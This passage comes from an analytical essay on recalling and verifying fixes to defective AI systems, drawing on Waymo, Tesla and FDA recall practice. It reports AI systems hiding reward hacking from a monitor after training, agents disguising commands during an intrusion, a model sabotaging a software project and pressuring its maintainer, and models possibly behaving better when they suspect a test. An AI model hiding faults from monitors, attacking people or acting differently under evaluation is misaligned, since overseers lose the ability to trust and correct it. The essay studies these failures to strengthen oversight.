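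The fair comparison for this result is a developer that releases the weak patch after two weeks and replaces it with the strong one after two months, which would lead to 22 incidents. The figure of 52 incidents assumes that the weak patch stays in place for a year, which a developer is unlikely to allow. Most of the improvement over the 52 incidents therefore comes from the better patch, and the restriction accounts for about ten incidents. The restriction is worthwhile if losing the function does less harm than about five incidents a month. A narrow restriction will usually meet this condition more easily than a full shutdown.

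Checking the patch before restoring the function matters as much as restricting the function in the first place. If the patch removes only 30% of the harm and the supplier restores the function anyway, the total rises to 71, about the same as for a return. Waymo discovered that its June 2026 fix was inadequate only after its cars were back on the freeways. By the end of November, it was following only the first half of the combined course. Its cars were off the freeways, but its recall filing included no final fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

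### Where the calculation fails

A defect with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people adds almost nothing to a count of incidents, but its expected toll is ten deaths a year, the same as for a defect that kills ten people every year. With the defect that kills every year, the supplier can measure whether a patch reduces the deaths and try again if it doesn't. With the rare one, the supplier would have to guess both how likely the disaster is and how well a patch would work, and it might find out that it was wrong only when the disaster happened.

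For such dangers, a supplier should act on a threshold fixed in advance. O'Brien and colleagues' example is evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism by the same methods. The developer would then limit the model to a list of safety-critical customers and move everyone else to an older model. Sometimes even that leaves too much access. In one of their imagined cases, users get past a model's filters and obtain a method for making rabies airborne. The company cuts off every customer, including those on its approved list, because attackers might break into their accounts.

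**Unknown efficacy.** AI incident records can't supply a typical value for *e*. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 incident entries from three public repositories and classified the reported responses in 6,893 of them. They recorded restrictions, lawsuits, payments and promises, but not whether these reduced the harm or whether the organisation did what it had announced.

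A supplier that relies on a patch's average expected effect can miss a better option. Suppose a patch is equally likely to remove 90% of the harm or 30%. The average is 60%, which gives the same 52 incidents as before, but the real outcome will be about 18 or about 86. A test that distinguishes the two cases lets the supplier keep the restriction if the patch removes only 30%. A large test does not help if its scoring is too lenient. In simulations in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, a simple approval rule combined with a strongly over-optimistic evaluator led to harm in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, whether it used 5,000 samples or 80,000.

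The calculation counts no further incidents after a shutdown, but users will still have questions and may take them to a competitor. If 80% of them moved to a service that causes harm 1.5 times as often, it would cause about 143 incidents among them over the rest of the year, making the shutdown worse than doing nothing. If the competitor's service were half as dangerous as the original, the total would be about 48. Suppliers would like to believe that their competitors are worse, so any supplier that makes this argument should have to run the same test questions on competitors' products and publish the results.

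A shutdown also doesn't correct the answers people have already received. *AI Debris* (2026) proposes a formal withdrawal procedure that starts by preserving a record of the decisions the AI system influenced. A supplier that deletes its logs along with the model can no longer find the people it needs to warn.

### The choice in three invented cases

**A hosted chatbot.** The company behind the dose chatbot has confirmed that its dangerous answers poison two people a day, or 60 a month. It can send all questions about doses to a pharmacist within three days, which stops 90% of the harm, and expects to have a strong, tested patch after two months. This course leaves

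60 × [0.1 + 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.109 × 10] = 83 poisonings in a year,

compared with 720 if the company does nothing. A full shutdown would leave only six, but over the rest of the year it would also allow about 1,070 of the serious injuries that the chatbot prevents, at the earlier rate of three a day.

The company should restrict answers about doses immediately and restore them when the patch has passed its tests. This would leave 83 poisonings over the year, compared with 77 if the restriction stayed in place throughout, so restoring the function adds little risk and gives people back a useful service. About 65 of the 83 poisonings would happen after the function returns, so the company should keep working to prevent them. It could also wait longer before restoring answers about doses for small children, for whom a wrong dose is most dangerous.

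An $18 toy gets its answers over a network and sometimes tells children where to find matches, mostly late in long conversations. It causes ten incidents a month, and most children will lose interest in it within six months, so doing nothing would lead to 60 incidents in total. A return that started after two months would only reduce the total to 58, at the 4% response rate the CPSC found for goods under $20. A new filter could reach every toy that can talk, but if it stopped only half of the incidents, there would still be 33. Switching off the toy's conversations within three days would reduce the total to one.

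The maker should switch off the toys and refund every buyer it can identify, without asking for the toys back. Some children will miss the toy, but that harm is small compared with a house fire, and an ordinary toy can replace it. If the model instead ran on a chip inside the toy and needed no connection, the maker could not switch it off, and an $18 refund would bring in few toys. The maker would have to contact buyers directly through the shops' records and might need to offer them more than they paid.

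**A downloaded model.** A developer has published the weights of a model that accidentally gives wrong doses. The model causes ten incidents a month, spread evenly across its use, and a corrected version with an efficacy of 90% is ready after one month. Coverage should mean the share of use in this case. The lawyer Charles Samuels urged this measure at the CPSC's workshop, where he objected to comparing repairs with the number of products sold. As in the earlier example of published weights, 20 companies handle 90% of the questions. If the developer only posts the new file and 5% of use moves to it, 115 incidents remain in the first year. If 15 of the 20 companies install it, 53 remain, and if all 20 install it, 31 remain.

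The developer should publish the correction and phone all 20 companies the same day. The developer can't shut the system down, but each company can. Any company that can't install the new version quickly should stop answering questions about doses until it can.

If the defect is instead that the model helps people attack computer systems, *c* is close to zero for the use that matters, and none of the three remedies works. The developer would do better to find out which software weaknesses the model can exploit and privately tell the makers of that software, so that they can fix the weaknesses before attackers use them.

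## Testing whether the fix worked

How much harm a patch prevents depends mostly on its efficacy, which a supplier has to guess when choosing a remedy but can measure once the patch exists. Car recalls offer few models for measuring efficacy, because a completion rate only counts installations. The fullest public example is Waymo's recall over school buses. Waymo updated every car within two weeks, and a year later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked.

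### Waymo's school bus recall

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. On a two-lane road without a median, all 50 states require traffic in both directions to stop, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses.

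Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car past the bus to clear the road.

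Waymo's own monitoring caught the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The corrected software prioritizes staying still for a stopped school bus over clearing the road. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation", but its report gives no details of the tests. On 24 November Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA's defects office whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall. On 2 December Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo had nobody to notify because it owned all the vehicles.

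The school district in Austin, Texas, kept its own count of violations, using cameras on all 519 of its buses. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) listed 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district's videos run from 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo was still installing the update on 14 November. Some of the five cars may therefore not have had it yet, which makes those violations weaker evidence that the update failed.

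The later violations are harder to explain away. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, and two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 19 December a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. It had repeatedly asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, saying it believed its updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

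On 23 January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but can't enforce rules, opened its own case. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January, when an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus picking up children. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

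The fault that Waymo corrected in November does not appear to have contributed to this incident. The car moved because a person had given a wrong answer, so the same danger arose from a different cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when every car had the remedy. NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). It keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

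Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also promised to answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed more discussion of how recall procedures should treat software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

### Why a count of incidents is not enough

Most of the incidents came after the remedy, but this doesn't show that it failed, because the period after it was much longer. Austin's school year had run for 13 weeks by 17 November 2025, and the following year contained about 34 weeks of school. If, for example, NHTSA knew of 20 incidents from the 13 weeks and 21 from the 34, most would have happened after the remedy even though the weekly rate had fallen by about 60%.

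The number of cars on the road also matters. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 3,000 stopped school buses a week and illegally pass three of them, or one in 1,000. If the fleet doubles and meets 6,000 buses a week but still passes only three, the rate has halved to one in 2,000. The count can also fall without any improvement in the cars' driving, as it would every summer when schools close.

The denominator of a rate should measure how often the danger could have arisen. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, but most of those miles are nowhere near a school bus. A much better denominator would be the number of encounters with a stopped bus whose signals are on. Waymo can evidently estimate this, since its chief safety officer told a television station in January that the cars handle "thousands" a week. The company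 should publish the exact monthly figure and the number of illegal passes, because nobody outside it can calculate the rate without both.

The Austin school district's figures allow a rough check on whether the update worked. Between the letter of 20 November and mid-January, a period with about five weeks of school, the district added five violations to its list. At the earlier pace of 1.5 a week, it would have added seven or eight. If the update had changed nothing, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer.

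The same five violations are also compatible with an update that worked perfectly. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it corrected, while Austin had recorded 19 violations by then. At least seven of those 19 therefore probably had another cause, though a few may have come from the same fault without a citation that Waymo could link to it. If all 12 citations came from Austin, removing the fault completely would have prevented 12 of the 19 violations there (63%) and left an average of about three over the next five weeks. With that average, five or more would occur by chance about one time in five.

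Five violations therefore cannot show whether the remedy worked perfectly or not at all. But they do show that children in Austin were still in danger after the recall, which is what the school district cared about. In its query, NHTSA has to determine both whether the remedy worked and whether children are still in danger, and it can only do so by sorting the later incidents by cause. If the software again moved a car because the car seemed to be in a bus's way, the remedy didn't do what Waymo said it would. If remote workers gave wrong answers, the remedy was too narrow.

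A recall is supposed to remove a particular defect, and a car can have a serious defect and still be safer than the average driver, so comparisons with human drivers don't show whether the recall worked. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so Waymo's 24 in five months are less than 1% of the total. But Waymo's cars are also a small part of Austin's traffic, so that share doesn't show who drives better. Even so, Waymo may well be right that its cars pass fewer buses per encounter than people do.

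Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March is better evidence. At the winter's pace of about one violation a week, Austin alone would have recorded some 20 more by early November, so having none is very unlikely to be luck. But the November 2025 update may not be the cause, because Waymo has updated its software since then and might also have kept cars away from buses at school times. Citations also undercount violations, because they depend on a camera or a police officer seeing the car. The first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

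### How many trials a rare fault needs

A supplier should not have to learn from school bus cameras whether its patch works. It can test the patch before release, but a test of a rare fault has to be very large. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and one trial does not affect another. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

(1 − p)^n.

If this chance is below 5% for some value of *p*, a clean test is good evidence that the true rate is lower than that value. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

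p ≈ 3/n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about one in 100. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 clean trials, the figure used earlier for the dose chatbot.

The four-hour session in the Austin parking lot was far too small to show whether the fix worked. Waymo brought two cars, and even if each had approached a bus once a minute without a mistake, the 480 approaches would only have shown that the failure rate was below about one in 160. The session may not have been meant as a final test, because Waymo described its work with the district as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

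A test that allows no failures can also reject a good patch. Suppose a patch reduces the dose chatbot's rate of dangerous answers from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. In a test of 30,000 questions, the patched chatbot still has about a 26% chance of giving at least one dangerous answer and failing. A longer test that allows a few failures gives the same assurance and is less likely to reject a good patch.

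| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a patch with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 99% |

To show that a patch has reduced failures, testers also need to see failures in the old version. If the old version fails three times in 30,000 questions and the new one never fails in the same number, the difference could easily be luck. If both versions were equally likely to fail, there would be a one in eight chance that all three failures came from the old one. With five failures against none, the chance drops to one in 32. If the old version fails once in 10,000 questions, seeing five failures takes about 50,000 questions, and the new version must be tested on as many.

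These figures hold only if the trials represent real use. A tester who asks one question 30,000 times learns only about that question. The same problem is less obvious when a program generates 30,000 questions by changing the names and numbers in 100 templates. If the fault depends on the templates' wording, the test may be little more informative than 100 trials.

If the program that scores the answers misses one dangerous answer in five, testers need 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000. If it also wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, pharmacists will have about 37 false alarms to check by hand, which is manageable.

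Knowing where a fault occurs can make the test much smaller. Suppose all the chatbot's dangerous answers concern children whose weight the user gives in pounds, and such questions make up 1% of the total. An overall rate of one dangerous answer in 10,000 is then one in 100 among those questions, so 300 trials without a dangerous answer are enough to rule it out. This is a strong practical reason to look for the cause of a fault even after a restriction has stopped the immediate harm. But the smaller test is reliable only if the diagnosis is right. If the model makes the same mistake with weights in stones, the 300 trials will miss it, so a sensible test also includes a large random sample of questions.

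### When training hides the fault

Even a very large test can mislead if the patch has changed what the test detects. Developers often patch a model by training it against a monitor, a program that looks for signs of the bad behaviour. When the monitor finds some, the model's score falls, and training makes that behaviour less likely. But the score improves equally whether the model stops behaving badly or continues in a way the monitor doesn't recognise.

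Suppose the monitor for the dose chatbot flags doses in milligrams above the safe limit. After training, the model might write "three of the adult tablets" instead. The monitor would raise no alarm, but the child would get the same overdose. Nobody would have intended this, and the developer's charts would show a successful patch.

Bowen Baker and his colleagues at OpenAI saw something similar in a 2025 experiment. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat by scoring well without doing the task as intended. The researchers penalised a model whenever a second model detected cheating. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that, with prolonged training, the model kept cheating but no longer revealed its intent.

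Anyone who looked only for openly stated plans to cheat would have thought the penalty was working well. Baker and his colleagues concluded that developers may need to avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even if this makes the model perform less well.

Hochberg concludes that after such a patch, fewer alarms from the monitor used in training do not prove that the fault has gone, so the developer also needs a check that played no part in training. His argument comes from a simple mathematical model, which he has not tested by training a real language model, so it doesn't show how often patches hide faults in practice. The OpenAI experiment shows that something like this can happen, and the extra check is a small burden compared with releasing a patch that only looks successful.

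In December 2014 Volkswagen recalled about 500,000 diesel cars in the United States for a software update that was supposed to reduce their emissions. California's air regulator tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found only a limited benefit. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained software that recognised an official test and cut emissions only while it lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas training an AI system can hide a fault unintentionally, even when everyone wanted to remove it. In both cases, repeating the original test would not have helped, and California's regulator found the problem by testing under conditions that the software was not designed for.

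For the dose chatbot, pharmacists could read a random sample of complete answers and judge what a parent would actually give the child. Their judgments have to stay out of the training data. If the developer trains the model on them, or keeps producing patches until one satisfies the pharmacists, the check gradually becomes another training monitor. The developer can use the pharmacists' findings to understand a failure, but then needs new questions, and preferably another way of checking, to test the next patch.

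### A test plan

Whoever runs the tests should first reproduce the fault in the old version, using questions from complaints and logs and asking each one many times because the answers vary. If the old version gives a dangerous dose for a 22-pound child 40 times out of 200, and the patched version never does, the patch has clearly changed something. If the old version never fails either, a clean result for the patch doesn't show that it worked. The company therefore needs to keep a private copy of the defective version and reproduce everything around the model. For example, a test of Waymo's software without its remote workers could not have revealed what went wrong on 12 January.

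The company writes down the pass mark before anyone sees the patch's results. It should specify which answers count as dangerous, how many questions testers will ask and how many failures they will accept. For a limit of one dangerous answer in 100,000, it could allow one failure in about 475,000 questions. If people choose the mark afterwards, they will be tempted to set it at whatever the patch achieved.

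Repeated attempts weaken the mark in a similar way. A patch whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a team submits five such patches, the chance that at least one passes is 23% (1 − 0.95^5). The company should record every attempt and make the test longer after each failure.

The questions in the final test have to be new to the model and to the people who wrote the patch. They should vary whatever the fault might depend on, such as the medicine, the unit of weight, the language and how late in a conversation the question comes. They should also include cases where the same harm happens in another way, such as when a user gives the right weight but misreads the strength of the tablets. Once the developers have trained the model on a question it failed, they can keep that question permanently to check whether the old fault returns, but it no longer counts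 as unseen.

Next, testers look for new faults. Waymo's school bus problem was a side effect of a change to how the software predicted other road users, so the company had good reason to test its correction broadly. The most likely new fault is often the opposite of the old one. A car that always waits for a bus might block an ambulance, and a chatbot trained to be careful about doses might refuse ordinary questions. If refusals rise from 1% to 2% of a million questions a day, another 10,000 questions go unanswered each day. The pass mark should also limit such overcorrections, because otherwise a patch that makes the product useless will look the safest.

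A patch that passes can then go out in stages. The unseen drafts described earlier can supply hundreds of thousands of answers within hours, but they don't show how people react. A worried parent may push back against a cautious answer until the model gives in, which only live conversations will show. Each stage has to last long enough to be informative. If the company receives a million questions a day, it needs 30 days to collect 300,000 live answers with the patch at 1% of questions, and three days at 10%. It could hold the patch at 1% for a few days to catch large errors, then do most of the measuring at 10%.

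During the release, the company compares incident rates before and after the patch. Complaint counts are a poor measure because a safety notice leads more people to report problems, so complaints can rise even as the danger falls. Scoring a random sample of answers the same way in both periods is more reliable. The company can also run the old version on the same live questions without showing anyone its answers, which gives two rates from the same days and the same kinds of users. It needs to record the cause of each dangerous answer, so that it doesn't mistake a new fault that causes the same harm for a return of the old one.

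Finally, the company reopens the case if the harm passes a stated limit. If the patched chatbot gives one dangerous answer in 100,000, a million questions a day will produce ten on average. The daily count would exceed 20 by chance only about once in two years, so the company could set the limit at 20 and restore the restriction the same day the count passes it. It should do the same after a single confirmed poisoning from the fault it claimed to have fixed, whatever the daily count.

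Waymo could have set two such limits in November 2025. The first should have reopened the recall after one more case of a car driving off to clear the road for a stopped school bus, because Waymo had announced that its cars would no longer do this. The second would have been a rate of passes per encounter, whatever the cause. By mid-January Austin's schools had recorded five more violations, and the NTSB soon began to investigate. NHTSA kept its original investigation open throughout but did not begin its formal review of the remedy until almost ten months later.

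## Who should verify the fix

Waymo could report every car as remedied once it had installed its school bus update, before anyone outside the company had tested the new software. This is normal in American car recalls. The maker chooses the remedy, installs it and reports the count, and NHTSA looks more closely only if it sees a reason to. AI developers check their own patches in much the same way, usually without having to report anything. Regulators in other fields check more, but few of their checks test whether a remedy works.

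### What regulators check today

The most detailed criticism of NHTSA's checking is *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. NHTSA had told Congress in 2017 that it could not verify how many vehicles manufacturers had repaired. The auditors replied that NHTSA had the legal authority to inspect and investigate, but no procedure for doing so. In its 2025 study of completion rates, NHTSA still says it can't verify the counts with the data it has. This can be true even if the auditors were right, because NHTSA can demand detailed records but doesn't routinely collect them.

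The auditors' findings about remedies are more worrying. In 2014, after a discussion with the manufacturer, NHTSA decided not to investigate complaints about rear axles failing after the recall repair, and managers told staff to ignore further complaints unless they saw something "dramatic". In April 2015 an owner complained that a repaired vehicle's rear axle had failed and caused a rollover crash. NHTSA had already received 40 similar complaints. Its test centre then inspected 22 repaired vehicles and found compromised axles in six. NHTSA still did not open an investigation, and nobody recorded why.

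If those 22 vehicles were a fair sample, the high number of bad axles is unlikely to be chance. Even if one repaired vehicle in ten had a bad axle, inspectors would find six or more in a sample of 22 only about 2% of the time. A small outside test was enough to reveal a serious problem, but NHTSA failed to act on it. From 2012 to 2016, its staff identified 24 safety concerns about remedies and proposed investigating five of them, but managers turned down all five. NHTSA opened seven other investigations into remedies in those years but didn't record how staff had screened them.

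The FDA requires "effectiveness checks", but the recalling firm carries them out. FindLaw's *Recall strategy* reproduces the rule, which sets five levels of checks. The firm contacts every consignee (each hospital, shop or distributor that received the product) at level A, 10% at level C, 2% at level D and none at level E. FDA's *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness*, an archived staff manual, says the checks help verify that consignees received the notice and took appropriate action. They therefore measure coverage, and a hospital that promptly installed a software patch that didn't work would pass. According to the eCFR, the status reports that firms send to the FDA list notices, responses, products corrected and the results of these checks, but not evidence that a corrected product works.

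Setting the sample as a percentage is also a poor idea, because it leaves small recalls with too few checks. Suppose 5% of the hospitals in a recall ignored the notice. With 5,000 hospitals, a 2% sample means 100 random checks, which would almost certainly find at least one hospital that ignored it. With 50 hospitals, a 2% sample means one check, which would miss the problem about 95% of the time. Anyone checking an AI patch should likewise choose a set number of tests, not a percentage of conversations.

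The FDA audits some of the firms' checks, but it is short-staffed. It oversaw recalls of 3,934 medical devices in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). Officials told GAO that they often lacked the staff to review status reports or do in-person audits, and that closing recalls was on the "back burner", as MedTech Dive reported. The FDA was late in closing 73.9% of the device recalls that firms had reported finished, according to CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*.

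The CPSC relies on monthly progress reports from firms, many of which fail to send them. But it told the transport auditors that in roughly 60% of recalls its investigators also visited companies, distributors and shops to verify the information. At the end of a recall, the investigators may also look at incidents since it began. This is a crude test of efficacy, but the FDA's effectiveness checks include no similar test.

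The EU's AI Act divides oversight between two kinds of organisation. Market surveillance authorities are national agencies that police products already on sale. Notified bodies, often private companies, are approved by governments to assess certain products before sale and are paid by the manufacturer. Under Article 20, a provider that learns its high-risk system is dangerous must immediately investigate the cause. According to the European Commission, it must then tell the authority, and any notified body that certified the system, what was wrong and what it did about it. Article 20 doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the correction, and the EU has postponed the date the article takes effect.

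### The recall query on Tesla's Autopilot

NHTSA can examine a software remedy closely when it decides to. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). When NHTSA closed its defect investigation in April 2024, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked, according to its *EA22002 Close Resume*.

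Tesla's update made the warnings larger on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and required more attention near traffic controls away from highways. It suspended drivers from Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly ignored warnings. It also added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two. With this option on, accidentally cancelling the automatic steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably and the driver realises that Autopilot is off.

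NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine of them the car hit something or someone in its path, in six it lost grip, and in five the driver had accidentally turned off the automatic steering. When NHTSA's test centre covered the camera that watches the driver, it found that the warnings began at the same point before and after the update, as far as it could tell. In cars already on the road, the one-pull option was off until the owner turned it on in a menu, and drivers could change the setting while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after releasing it.

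Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show how well the update worked, because nobody outside Tesla knew how far those cars had driven with Autopilot on. The camera test is better evidence because it compared the warnings before and after the update under the same conditions. But it examined only one situation, and the update may have helped drivers whose camera was uncovered.

To fill the gap, NHTSA asked Tesla for the date each car received the update and the weekly miles driven on Autopilot with and without it. It also asked how many warnings drivers had received and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the changes would prevent. NHTSA can therefore ask for the vehicle-by-vehicle records it needs to verify a completion rate. A chatbot regulator could ask for almost the same information, with conversations in place of miles.

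Tesla reported that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had the remedy by the end of 2025 (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). That count presumably includes cars whose owners never switched on the one-pull option. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion in the two and a half years since it opened the query, so the public has no figure for how well the remedy works.

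Verification is harder when a remedy can change after installation. An AI developer can adjust a patch the week after it passes a test, and a deployer can weaken it by rewriting the system prompt. The verifier should therefore record the exact version and settings tested, and the result should lapse when either changes in a way that could affect the fault. Tesla also released separate updates, outside the recall, for crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes. If crashes fall after several updates, it is hard to tell which one was responsible, so the developer should report every relevant change, whether or not it calls the change a fix.

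### Five possible checkers

No existing organisation has everything an AI checker needs. The ratings below are judgments about how each type usually stands today.

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to reopen a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete, including logs and the defective version | High for its own system | None | Can restrict its system at any time |
| Paid outside evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | High, but few people have it | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | None |
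| Public institute | Mostly by agreement with the developer | High in security, lower in fields such as medicine | Good, though it answers to a government | Usually none |
| Regulator | Can demand records where a law covers the system | Uneven, with few staff | Good, but open to political pressure and lobbying | Strong where a law covers the system |
| Affected third parties | Only what they can observe | High for the harm, low for its cause | Good, unless they are suing or competing | Can complain or petition |

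The developer has to test first because nobody else can do it as quickly. It also sees problems that outsiders miss, and Waymo's own monitoring caught the first known school bus violation. But a developer benefits if people believe its fix works, so its word can't be enough for a serious defect.

Outside evaluators can learn a great deal if the developer gives them access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI cooperated with an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Hochberg reports that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined. No one could have established that figure without OpenAI's internal records. A less willing company could have refused access, and neither organisation could have compelled it to cooperate.

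Public institutes can also repeat an incident with later models, which is rarer. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute, which had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

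The newer models may have improved because they are less willing to attack anyone, or because they behave better when they suspect a test. In the second case, the improvement could disappear in ordinary use. Looking only at runs in which the model didn't mention a test would help a little, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The replay is good evidence that behaviour improved in this scenario, but much weaker evidence that the newer models are safe outside it.

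The institute also told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. A checker therefore has to verify a fix by observing what a model does, not by questioning it about right and wrong. The institute was well placed to do this because it already had the scenario. But it was investigating an incident in its own test, so another organisation should examine how that test was set up.

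People affected by a system can notice failures that its developer has missed. According to Hochberg, OpenAI recognised the intruders at Hugging Face as its own agents only after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Austin's bus cameras recorded violations after Waymo's fix, and Topka cited the school district's count when she questioned the company for NHTSA. Even one person can start an official review. In September 2026 a petitioner sent NHTSA three video links and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones. Sixteen days later, NHTSA opened a review of about 1,000 vehicles to decide whether to grant the petition, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

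Few chatbot failures are recorded on camera. When a chatbot recommends a wrong dose, the closest equivalent to Austin's buses would be poison helplines and hospitals. They handle poisonings regardless of which chatbot gave the advice, and they have no reason to protect its developer. If they asked every caller or patient where the dose came from and recorded the product and date, they could show whether poisonings linked to one chatbot had fallen after a patch. The developer or a regulator would still have to find out why.

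### Reporting the fix as well as the incident

Records from hospitals and deployers are useful only if somebody collects them. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes adverse event reporting for AI, modelled on systems in medicine and transport. Such systems collect reports of adverse events, meaning harm linked to a product in use, and often of near misses too. A government has to decide which events to include, what information to collect, who must report and by when, who may see the reports, and what penalties or protections apply.

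Gailmard and colleagues would at first require reports only for a narrow set of severe events and leave the rest voluntary. A broad or vague duty could bring in too many poor reports, or lead companies to do the minimum. Voluntary reporting has a precedent in aviation, where American pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which cannot take away their licences.

Such a system depends on someone recognising the harm. A parent who never learns that a dose was wrong won't report it, and people who enjoy a flattering chatbot won't complain about it. The reports also don't show how many conversations went well, so a regulator can't calculate a failure rate from them. They are most useful for spotting new problems. To find out whether a patch worked, the regulator also needs the developer's test results and a count of how often the AI was used.

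Hochberg's proposal would supply part of this. He argues that developers should report incidents, patches and the results of independent checks to an independent body, because training can hide a fault and developers hold the evidence needed to tell whether it has. If the two proposals were combined, the body could give each fix a case number and attach later reports of the same harm to it, so that a recurring fault would stand out.

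For the dose chatbot, the developer's report should give the date of the first credible complaint, the affected versions, and the version and settings of the patch. It should also state the pass mark, the number of test questions, every failure and every earlier attempt. Each month, the developer should add the number of questions about doses and the estimated number of dangerous answers. Existing law requires much less. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the reports don't have to include evidence that a fix worked.

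A reporting duty also needs enforcement. Carmakers have had to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems since 2021, and NHTSA has investigated Tesla for repeatedly filing those reports late, according to CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems*. An AI body could compare developers' reports with those from deployers, hospitals and insurers. If a hospital reports a poisoning that the developer should have known about but did not report, the body should ask the developer why.

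### Secrecy, cost and capture

Developers have good reasons to keep test questions and technical details confidential, and to have outside checkers work on the developer's own computers. A detailed report could expose trade secrets or help attackers find what a patch missed, and published questions lose their value because developers may train on them. But these risks don't justify hiding totals, such as the number of reported failures. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a query into a software fix for frozen rear-view cameras in Ford's Maverick pickup. NHTSA states that five owners had complained after the fix, but redacts the number of failures that Ford had reported. Publishing that number would give owners useful information and reveal very little to competitors.

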